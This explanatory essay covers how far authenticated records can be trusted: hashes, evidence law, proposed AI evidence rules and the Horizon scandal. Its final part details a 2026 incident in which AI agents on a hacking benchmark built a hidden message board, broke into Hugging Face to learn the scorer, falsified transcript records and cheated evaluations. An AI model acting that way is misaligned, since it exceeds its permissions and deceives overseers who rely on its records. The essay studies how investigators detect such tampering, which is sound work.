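These methods mostly detect mistakes that people make when they invent data, and a language model that can write and run code may not make them. In 2023, Taloni and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a clinical dataset in which one corneal operation had better results than another. Biostatisticians who examined it for *Nature* found it unconvincing because measurements before and after surgery were not related as they would be in real patients, and too many patients' ages ended in certain digits. In 2025, Taloni's group gave a customised model instructions based on forensic checks, and its datasets showed fewer signs of fabrication.

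Both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they probably overstate how easily a reviewer would catch an AI-made dataset today. Carlisle predicted in his lecture that AI would make it easier to produce spreadsheets that evade the best defences. A program that draws random numbers will usually produce the right amount of scatter, so a test for too little variation will find nothing. A complete set of whole-number scores will always pass GRIM. Relations between many variables and agreement with facts outside the dataset are harder to imitate, but a reviewer can only check the relations that somebody has thought of.

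If a capable AI can fabricate data that passes these checks, that changes the value of a clean result more than the value of a suspicious one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the checks flag 5% of honest datasets and 90% of datasets fabricated by hand. A pass then has a likelihood ratio for fabrication of 0.10/0.95, which cuts the odds of fabrication to about a tenth of what they were. If the same checks flag only 10% of datasets fabricated by a capable AI, the ratio is 0.90/0.95, and a pass barely changes the odds. A copied block of rows is still strong evidence that something is wrong, whether a person or an AI produced it.

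Carlisle doubts that editors and readers will ever reliably tell true data from false by inspecting it. He would rather have institutions keep a protected record of each measurement from the instrument to the analysis. Reviewers would then check where the numbers came from instead of how they look.

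## Establishing what an authenticated digital record proves

The kind of protected record Carlisle wants for each measurement depends on tools that make later changes to a file detectable. If a log passes all their checks, a reviewer can be nearly certain that nobody has changed it since a particular moment. But the checks cannot detect whether the log was already wrong at that moment.

### A log of four entries

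For the leaked document, suppose the firm's mail server keeps the following log. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Time | Event | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Agent's account opens the file | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03:55 | Clerk's account sends the file to an outside address | 7c1e | b942 |
| 3 | 14:04:20 | Agent's account closes the file | b942 | 05fa |
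| 4 | 14:10:00 | Server makes a backup | 05fa | e3d7 |

A hash is a short code that a fixed procedure calculates from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a widely used procedure, the code is always 256 bits long, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code. If the procedure has no flaw, finding a second file with the same hash as a given one would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older procedure.

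If someone recorded the log's hash on the day of the leak, and the reviewer's copy has the same hash, the copy is identical to the log on that day. The comparison proves nothing if a person who changed the log could also have changed the recorded hash.

Each entry in the table contains the hash of the entry before it, which makes this a chained log. Suppose someone changes "clerk's account" to "agent's account" in entry 2. Entry 2 then has a new hash, but entry 3 still contains the old one, b942. Correcting entry 3 changes its hash too, so the hash stored in entry 4 no longer matches. A person with full control of the server could recalculate the whole chain, so the firm needs to keep a recent hash out of that person's reach. If the server sends its last hash to an outside company every night, a rewritten chain will not match it. Entries made since the last hash was sent lack this protection,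 and the chain cannot reveal an event that the server never recorded.

A digital signature adds evidence about who vouched for the file. The signer uses a secret number, called a private key, to calculate the signature from the file's hash, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these contents. It does not show who used the key or whether the contents are true, since the key's owner can sign a false file.

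For a trusted timestamp, an outside service takes the record's hash, adds the time from its own clock and signs both. This prevents backdating because it shows that the contents existed by that time, but it does not show when they were first written. Someone could have changed the record unnoticed between the event and the timestamp, so a reviewer should ask how long that interval was.

Now suppose the agent sent the file while logged in to the clerk's account. The server correctly recorded the account, and anyone reading entry 2 will blame the clerk. The hashes match, the chain is unbroken, and the signature and timestamp are valid. These checks only compare the entry with an earlier version of itself, so they can't show that the agent sent the file. Nor can they detect a false entry that a person or program deliberately wrote before signing it.

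Suppose, for illustration, that before any checks there is a 90% chance that the log correctly identifies the sender, a 4% chance that it was wrong from the start, and a 6% chance that someone changed it later. Passing the checks rules out only the later change. The chance that the log is right rises to 90/94, or about 96%, and the chance that it was wrong from the start rises slightly, to 4.3%. More checks of the same kind cannot raise the 96% any further, just as more rounds of the Rabin–Miller test could not reduce the risk of a memory fault.

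### What US courts require

In US federal courts, the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly treat authenticity and accuracy as separate questions. To authenticate a record under Rule 901(a), the party offering it must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the record is what the party claims. The judge need only find that a reasonable jury could be convinced. A witness who recognises the people in a video can be enough to put it before the jury. A reviewer who learns that a court admitted a log therefore knows only that somebody gave a plausible account of where it came from.

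Since 2017, two other rules have let a qualified person certify electronic records in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the person usually certifies that the copy and the original have the same hash. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system that produces accurate results. An engineer might certify under 902(14) that the reviewer's copy of the mail log matches the server's, and under 902(13) that the server creates such logs automatically and reliably.

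Neither certificate would settle who sent the file. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, stresses that Rule 902(13) concerns authenticity and does not assure reliability. Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules. Under the committee's original note on 902(13), the other side can still object that certified information is unreliable.

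One of the authentication rules confuses the two questions. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a proponent authenticate an item by describing the process or system behind it and showing that the process or system "produces an accurate result". The other examples in Rule 901(b) are ways of authenticating a particular document, recording or image, whereas 901(b)(9) concerns whether a system works. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to abolish 901(b)(9). He argues that the low threshold for authenticity is the wrong standard for deciding whether a system works, especially when the system is an AI tool.

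The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, agreed that the rule is problematic but advised against considering abolishing it for now. He was concerned that parties may need the rule to authenticate readings from simple machines, such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors.

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examined how courts use the rule by reviewing the federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss it. It found only 19, and the proponent had relied on the rule in just two. In 13, the judge or a party mentioned the testimony of a witness with knowledge as an alternative. Most of the cases concerned phones, computers, GPS devices or systems of similar complexity, and hardly any involved a simple machine. Courts decide many such disputes without a written opinion, so these cases may not be typical.

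In some of the opinions, judges also asked for proof of accuracy when the question was authenticity. In one case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that someone had allegedly decrypted and organised with AI. The judge refused to admit them all in advance, partly because the certificate did nothing to show where the information came from or whether it was reliable. In another case, a court held that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy.

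Imwinkelried is probably right that the accuracy requirement is in the wrong place, but removing it could do harm. The essay points out that people without technical expertise sometimes present computer records in court, and that Rule 901(b)(9) may then be the only rule that makes anyone ask whether the system works. It concludes that the rule should perhaps stay until the committee has considered such cases.

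### Records made with a dispute in view

Why someone made a record also affects how far a reviewer should trust it. The hearsay rule normally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert, but Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record or supplied its information at about the time of the event, and the business must have kept it, and made records like it, as a regular practice. Under 803(6)(E), the exception does not apply if the opponent shows that the source of the information or how the record was prepared indicates a lack of trustworthiness.

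The leading case on motive is *Palmer v. Hoffman*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1943. In December 1940, a train hit a car at a crossing in Massachusetts, injuring the driver, Howard Hoffman, and killing his wife. Hoffman claimed that the train had failed to sound its whistle, ring its bell or show a light. Two days after the accident, a railroad manager and a state official interviewed the train's engineer. The engineer died before the trial, and the railroad offered his signed statement as a record made in the regular course of business.

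The Court refused to treat the engineer's statement as a business record. Payrolls and bills of lading help a railroad to run, but this statement's primary use was "in litigating, not in railroading". The Court added that a company cannot turn such statements into business records by collecting them after every accident. An engineer who had forgotten to blow the whistle had as much reason to say he blew it as one who had remembered. If both would have given the same account, the statement's likelihood ratio was close to 1, even if the signature was authentic.

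The present rule does not exclude every record made for a dispute. Its drafters preferred a flexible test of trustworthiness, and their note contrasts two decisions about doctors' reports on people claiming for injuries. One court excluded a report offered by the party that had commissioned it, while another admitted a report offered by the opposing party. A motive to favour one side weakens a report only when the report does favour that side. Similarly, if a developer admits in its own incident report that its agent caused the leak, having written the report with a lawsuit in mind is no reason to discount the admission.

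A reviewer can apply the same reasoning to the file on the leak. The mail server makes its log every day, whether or not anything goes wrong, and the firm needs the log to deliver mail. The second AI wrote its account only because of the incident. A valid signature on that account would show which system produced it, but would not make it a routine record. An agent's transcript is harder to classify because it is routine, but the agent may be able to influence it.

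Rule 803(6)(E) may not apply to the server's log, because the hearsay rule concerns statements by people. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit held that a marker and coordinates that Google Earth had placed on a map automatically were not hearsay. Furman gives a similar reason to doubt that the rule covers AI output. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. An automatic log can therefore reach a jury without passing the trustworthiness test that a clerk's handwritten ledger must pass.

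### Proposed rules for AI evidence

Furman's committee has drafted two rules on AI evidence. One of them, Rule 707, would cover output that a party openly presents as AI-generated, such as the result of a facial recognition search. Rule 702 requires a party offering a human expert's opinion to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid this requirement by having a technician who knows nothing about the software run it and print the answer. Rule 707 would impose the same requirements when no expert testifies, if the output would count as expert testimony had a person given it.

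In August 2025, the committee published a version of the rule that covered all "machine-generated" evidence. It received 59 written comments by the deadline, of which 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the wording was too broad. The committee then limited the rule to artificial intelligence, added a requirement to notify the other side, and required expert testimony except in exceptional circumstances.

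Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department disagreed, believing that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative needs. Others feared the rule would have the opposite of its intended effect. The Washington Legal Foundation supports the aim of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries, but it argued in a submission described in WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the published wording would let in more of it.

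The revised draft partly answers that objection by normally requiring an expert. Opponents could also take useful questions from the proposed note, under which judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. Under the note, any output that satisfied Rule 702 or 707 would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but satisfying 901(b)(9) would not be enough to admit it.

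The other draft, Rule 901(c), is for deepfakes, meaning fabricated material that someone presents as genuine. An opponent who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. This requirement is partly meant to stop people from dismissing real evidence merely by calling it fake. The proponent would then have to satisfy the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. This standard is higher than Rule 901(a)'s but still modest. A video that the judge thought 55% likely to be genuine would meet it, although the opponent could still argue to the jury that the video was fake.

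The committee had discussed the subject at six previous meetings (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026), but the minutes of its May 2026 meeting show that members still disagreed about whether courts need the rule. Only 15 of the 931 federal trial judges who replied to a survey had faced a deepfake challenge. Some members argued that courts have always dealt with forgeries and that presenting fabricated evidence is already a crime. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn wrote in 2020 that courts have sufficient tools, and still holds that view, according to Starling Lab (2026).

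Those in favour replied that deepfakes are easier to make than older forgeries, harder to detect and more persuasive to juries. They also noted that the rules change slowly. The survey is weak evidence that deepfakes are rare in court, because people don't challenge a fake they don't recognise.

Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department raised the more difficult problem that, if deepfakes are undetectable, an opponent may never be able to produce the initial evidence the rule demands. Capra acknowledged this, but suggested that the device an item came from, or its place among other files, could sometimes be enough. The opponent would then rely on the item's provenance rather than its appearance. This helps only if the opponent can get access to the device or the surrounding files, which the proponent often holds.

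Both drafts have stalled. In May the committee decided not to republish Rule 707 and to study both drafts further with outside experts, and in June it reported this to its parent committee. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule is necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission by Lawyers for Civil Justice.

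That month, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for judges to tell whether recordings are genuine, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving the rulemaking project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and about how to define AI. For now, US courts still use the existing rules.

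### The Post Office Horizon cases

The greatest known harm from trusting computer records in court came from Horizon, ordinary accounting software supplied by Fujitsu that post offices across the United Kingdom used from 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office generally required the subpostmaster to make up the difference. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters itself for theft, fraud or false accounting.

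A change in English law made these prosecutions easier at about the same time. Since 1984, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act had required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It thought the requirement was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex, and accepted an argument that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by wrong data entry. The repeal took effect in 2000. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

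Horizon's errors were often hard to detect. In 2015, for example, a worker in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded transferring £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. Because of a fault, Horizon entered the transfer four times, creating an apparent shortage of £24,000. This did not require anyone to tamper with the records. Fujitsu's archive of Horizon data had checksum seals, which served the same purpose as hashes, and Fujitsu staff described the seals in witness statements for prosecutions. The seals could show that the data had not changed in the archive, but not whether the cash was missing.

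Subpostmasters found the presumption almost impossible to rebut, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence about Horizon's faults. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly called the helpline about unexplained shortages. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer for the trial and could not identify a fault in the software. In 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and that the loss was real. Castleton also had to pay about £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him.

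Seema Misra, another subpostmaster, did challenge Horizon with the help of an expert. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Shortly before her trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a fault that affected about 60 branches. According to notes of their meeting, the fault could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data, but nobody told her defence about it.

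Even a system that rarely makes mistakes can produce many false accusations if prosecutors look only at accounts with shortages. In an invented example, 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software wrongly shows a large shortage in one of every 50,000 accounts. That is about 10 false shortages in 520,000 accounts a year. If thefts cause another 30, a quarter of the people under suspicion are innocent, although the software gets 99.998% of accounts right. A general claim that the system is reliable therefore does little to establish whether a particular shortage is real.

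Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon. The legal position began to change in December 2019, when the High Court ruled in a civil case brought by 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters. Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust, and that its faults had caused false shortages. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied. Much of the evidence came from Fujitsu's own records of reported faults, including its Known Error Log, which the Post Office had been reluctant to disclose.

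In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect expected defendants to prove that no loss had occurred. In 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own Act. The public inquiry's first report, in 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

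The Post Office's disclosure failures also contributed. The presumption did the most damage in combination with them, because defendants needed evidence of a fault to question the records and needed the prosecutor's documents to find that evidence. With proper disclosure, they might have had enough evidence to overcome the presumption. Section 69 would not necessarily have protected them, because prosecutors could often satisfy it with a certificate from someone responsible for the computer.

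In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed to the Ministry of Justice that a party relying on computer records should first disclose the system's known faults and how it was managed and audited. If this disclosure was inadequate or raised doubts, the party would have to prove that the records were reliable. Unlike draft Rule 901(c), which requires the opponent to produce evidence first, the proposal starts with the party more likely to have it.

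The 2024 Act did not change the presumption, which was still law when the Ministry of Justice consulted on reforming it for criminal cases in England and Wales from January to April 2025. The ministry asked whether reform should cover evidence that software generates but exclude material that a device merely captures, such as photographs and text messages. With that exclusion, prosecutors would not have to prove that a phone works before using a message from it.

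The case also shows a weakness in the revised Rule 707, which is limited to artificial intelligence. Horizon was a conventional accounting program, so the rule would probably not cover it. The published draft, which covered all machine-generated evidence, might have. The same problem would arise in many AI investigations, because the logs that show what an agent did usually come from ordinary servers and databases.

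### European and Chinese presumptions

The European Union also has presumptions about electronic records, but they are much narrower than the English one. They come from the eIDAS Regulation of 2014, which the EU amended in 2024 to add electronic ledgers, and they apply only to "qualified" services, whose providers must pass regular audits and answer to a national supervisor. In China, the Supreme People's Court issued rules for online litigation in 2021 that cover data stored on a blockchain, a log of linked entries that is usually copied across many computers.

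| Record | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| EU qualified electronic seal (an organisation's digital signature) | The data are unaltered and their stated origin is correct |
| EU qualified timestamp | The date and time are accurate and the data attached to them are unaltered |
| EU qualified electronic ledger | The entries are unaltered and in the correct chronological order |
| Chinese blockchain record that passes a technical check | Nobody has tampered with the data since they went onto the blockchain |

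None of these presumptions covers whether the contents are true. If the mail server's log had a qualified seal, an EU court would presume that the log came from the firm and that nobody had altered it since it was sealed. The court would still have to decide who used the clerk's account. Similarly, a ledger could prove that entry 2 came after entry 1 without proving that either was true. An EU court may not reject a timestamp or a seal merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the party relying on an unqualified one has to prove what the court would presume from a qualified one.

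The Chinese rules go further and cover disputes about the data's history before storage. If a party gives evidence or reasons to think the data were false before they went onto the blockchain, the court must examine the point. It looks at where the data came from, how a system generated them and whether other evidence supports them, and it can require the party relying on the data to prove or explain their authenticity. If that party cannot do so and nothing else corroborates the data, the court does not accept them as authentic.

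The court separately considers whether a record was tampered with after it was stored. It looks at whether the storage platform meets national requirements, whether the platform has ties to a party that could have improperly interfered, and whether its technology and procedures were sound. A platform could satisfy the court on all three points even if the record was already false when it was stored.

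An earlier case shows why the period before storage matters. In 2018 the Hangzhou Internet Court heard a claim that a website had copied a newspaper article. The claimant had used an outside service to capture the web page and its source code and put a hash of the files on two public blockchains. The court confirmed that the hashes matched, but it also examined whether the service was independent of the claimant and whether its capture method was reliable. These checks mattered because the hashes would also have matched if the service had captured a fake page.

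The Chinese approach suits the review of AI incidents better than a general presumption that computers work, because a reviewer can accept that a log is intact without accepting that its contents are true. But like Rule 901(c) and the English presumption, it requires the party disputing the data to first give some reason for doubt, which an outsider who has never seen the system may not have. A reviewer with the power to demand documents can start with the known faults of the system that made the log, the list of people and programs able to write to it, and the delay between each event and its signature.

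## Reviewing logs that an AI system could have altered

An agent's transcript is harder to rely on than a mail server's log because the agent may be able to alter the record of its own actions. Signing the transcript does not help if the agent alters it before then. The reviewers who investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face worked with transcripts of this kind and explained in detail how they checked them.

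### The attack and the evidence

In July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. An agent passes by using one specified weakness to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target program, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, discovered a way to leave one another messages on a shared board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked.

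The agents believed that this scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the belief gave the agents a motive to tamper. At least 20% of them expressed a clear interest in doing so.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They worked mainly from a copy of the board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained some falsified tool records. Every case the reviewers found was a small test and easy to spot.

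That percentage could overstate or understate the problem. If, for illustration, each transcript held 1,000 tool records and each of the 96 had three false ones, only about one record in 4,500 would be false, so a general picture built from thousands of records should be reliable. But an agent has the most reason to falsify the few records that would show it cheating, which are also the ones an investigator most wants to read.

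The agents' aims also made this file easier to review than some future ones will be. Whenever they explained in their reasoning why they wanted to tamper, they meant to fool the scorer, not people. They showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, and often remarked in it that a test had worked. Agents that expected human investigators might be more careful.

### Enlarging the dataset

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. To find out how much this set left out, the reviewers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the reviewers found the agents behind only three. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six.

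Fifteen messages are too few to measure the gap, because three out of fifteen is compatible with a true share from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Some searches fail even when the author is present, so the set probably held about 30% of the relevant activity.

So a selection designed to capture the attack had missed most of it. Anthropic's first transcript scan had a similar weakness, since it also depended on somebody's idea of where the trouble would be. For the reviewers' third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the board's address. There were 1,196, some of them already in the first set.

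The larger set changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The reviewers learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying tool records. By then they had written two drafts, both of which warned that the data might be incomplete.

### What tracing 100 messages can establish

With the larger set, the reviewers randomly sampled another 100 messages and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the likely author but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or a system reset had erased that part. It could not find an author for the last message.

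If 3% of all messages came from agents outside the dataset, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. So even if the sample had contained none, a reviewer could have said with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 3%. With one such message, the limit rises to about 4.7%, or nearly 3,000 of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a reasonable best estimate, but the sample alone rules out only shares below about 95%.

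The AI may also have reported matches that do not exist, because the reviewers told it to be exhaustive and to try again creatively when it failed. It found fewer authors in the first dataset than OpenAI did, which is reassuring. The reviewers could test for false matches directly by including some messages whose authors are known to be missing and counting how often the AI claims to have found them.

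Even with a larger sample, the method cannot provide information about agents that never posted on the board or show whether the transcripts are accurate. It measures only how much of the board's traffic the transcripts cover. A transcript can contain the exact action that posted a message and still include a false record elsewhere.

### Comparing the sources and looking for gaps

The board was useful because it preserved messages that the transcripts had lost. Two of the untraced messages came from one agent whose transcript was missing a stretch after a reset. The agent later saw the messages on the board and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. From the timing and length of resets, the reviewers separately estimated that 3% to 4% of these agents' activity had disappeared in this way, which fits the two messages in 100. Because of these gaps and transcripts that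 ended early, the reviewers had transcripts for a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The machines kept resetting, so gaps like these are ordinary, and a file without any would have been odd. But a gap could also hide tampering. Some agents wanted to remove earlier entries from their transcripts. The reviewers saw none succeed, but they could not rule out that some had.

The board had a similar weakness. Agents sometimes tried to delete or edit messages, apparently without success. But by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted the board, and OpenAI didn't copy it until July 20. The reviewers had no transcripts from those last days. They thought significant changes were unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them.

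The transcripts also did not record when each action happened. The reviewers reconstructed the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock or a dated reply, and estimated the rest. When they hid a known time and tried to predict it from its neighbours, half the predictions were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. This test had two weaknesses. Its roughly 139,000 cases came mostly from stretches with many known times, and the known times came largely from tool records, a kind of record that some agents had falsified. OpenAI therefore supplied the correct times for 20 actions, a small sample but one that did not depend on the agents' records, and the reconstruction was accurate to within a few minutes.

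Hugging Face's own forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face also reported cutting off the agents on July 13, and the transcripts show them losing access at that time. This agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two transcripts, because OpenAI's agents did not write Hugging Face's records. But the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so a careful reviewer would still ask which of its logs they could have reached.

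### Would larger falsifications have left a trail?

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently ambitious and successful tampering might be invisible in the transcripts, but they think this unlikely. The small tests they found fell far short of falsification that erases its own traces, and if agents had attempted anything that ambitious, the reviewers would expect to have seen some intermediate cases.

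Mowshowitz identified the weakness of using transcripts to rule out tampering with those same transcripts in a section heading of Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026): "The Transcripts Say That The Transcripts Could Not Be Tampered With". The argument is not entirely circular, though, because the reviewers do more than note that the transcripts contain no sign of tampering. They make a claim about how tampering develops, then look for the traces that process should leave.

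Good evidence supports that claim in this case. The agents' methods improved in recognisable stages over about two days. Agents that made progress usually announced it on the board, others copied them, and failed experiments seem to have crashed some agents' own runs. A group that worked like this would find it hard to go from small tests to wholesale falsification without leaving traces of the steps in between.

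How much the absence of a trail proves depends on whether reviewers would have noticed one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer gives large-scale falsification a 10% chance before searching, and expects it to come with ten intermediate attempts that, for simplicity, never happen without it. If a search has an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, it will miss all ten 2.8% of the time, and finding none lowers the reviewer's estimate from 10% to about 0.3%. If there is also a one-in-four chance that the search cannot recognise such attempts at all, it will miss all ten 27% of the time, and finding none lowers the estimate only to about 3%.

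The second calculation is closer to what happened. The reviewers' first search for deception found none of the falsified records. A later search aimed at tampering missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. Wijk and colleagues think it missed them mostly because falsification is often complex and hard for an AI classifier to follow. If so, the search is worst at finding the more sophisticated cases, and it would produce a file full of obvious tests whether or not intermediate cases existed.

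The argument would also fail in some circumstances that have nothing to do with the search:

- Agents may have practised at another time. OpenAI says its agents had used unauthorised boards during training since May, but that period was outside the investigation.
- A single discovery could take agents from small tests to full control in one step. A more capable model might not need to practise at all.
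- An agent that gained full control could remove the record of its earlier attempts. The reviewers saw no sign of this up to July 13, but agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems during the following week.
- The agents may not have needed to falsify much. One false record at the right moment could make a cheat look legitimate, and it would leave no trail of larger attempts.

The reviewers looked for subtle falsification and for agents using it to achieve some further goal, and found neither. Their argument supports the main account of the attack, which would be wrong only if many agents had coordinated to falsify their records without mentioning it on the board. It gives much less reason to trust any single line in a transcript.

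### Estimating what the searches missed

When two searches cover the same files, reviewers can use the overlap to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose search A finds 60 transcripts with falsified records, search B finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. B found 40 of A's 60, or two-thirds. If B is equally good at finding the cases A missed, its 50 cases are two-thirds of the total, so the total is 75. The two searches found 70 different cases between them, which leaves about five undiscovered.

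total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. It works only if being in the first catch doesn't change a fish's chance of being in the second.

Searches for falsified records will often break this condition, because the obvious cases are easy for both searches to find. Suppose there are 100 obvious cases, of which each search finds 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which each finds 10%. Each search then finds 100 cases, and on average 82 are on both lists. The formula estimates a total of 122. Since the searches have found 118 different cases, the reviewer concludes that about four are missing, when 82 are. If neither search could find any subtle cases, they would find 99 different cases between them and the formula would give 100. The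 reviewer would then think that one case was missing, when 101 were. A large overlap can therefore result from a shared blind spot as well as from thorough searching.

Wijk and colleagues did not rely on an estimate of this kind. Doing so would have been unsafe because their searches used the same AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with different instructions, and even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. A better way to measure the misses is to plant falsified records of varying subtlety in copies of the transcripts and count how many the search finds, although this covers only the kinds of falsification that somebody thought to plant.

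### An analyst that had taken part

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved were copies of it, and the rest were copies of an internal OpenAI model. An evaluation in June gave the reviewers further reason to be wary. METR (2026) had estimated how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could manage, and the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the estimates as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

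The reviewers used an AI mainly because there was so much material. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read. Wijk and colleagues say a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. They checked the AI's work by hand where they could, but it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the extracts were hard to understand out of context.

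The reviewers caught some mistakes by the analysis agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second analysis agent, it replied that the first may have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

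The reviewers noticed no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have detected one. They also worried that reading about agents that helped one another might make the model more inclined to protect those agents. These concerns matter most when the model reports that a search found nothing, because that claim depends on its honesty and competence, while a claim that an agent did something harmful usually comes with an extract that a person can read. The case against large-scale falsification depends on several reports that a search found nothing.

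A model from another company would have had less reason to protect these agents, though it might have missed some of the same things as GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers could also have searched the same transcripts with two unrelated models and then read the passages on which the models disagreed.

Readers criticised the investigation's terms as well as its methods. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation covered, could redact anything not already public, and provided about $400,000 worth of access to its models for the analysis. Some critics said nobody should call such a report independent. METR took no payment, and Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions,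 though they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators also had less access than METR had asked for a month earlier. According to The Decoder, METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and eventually had nearly complete transcripts, but they could not run the internal model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. Running it might have shown whether the model would falsify records on a larger scale when given the opportunity.

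OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes it as a 37-page account covering the period from before the attack to the days afterwards. Agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation, because both draw on OpenAI's data and OpenAI based its report partly on the outside investigation.

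### Incidents that somebody caught

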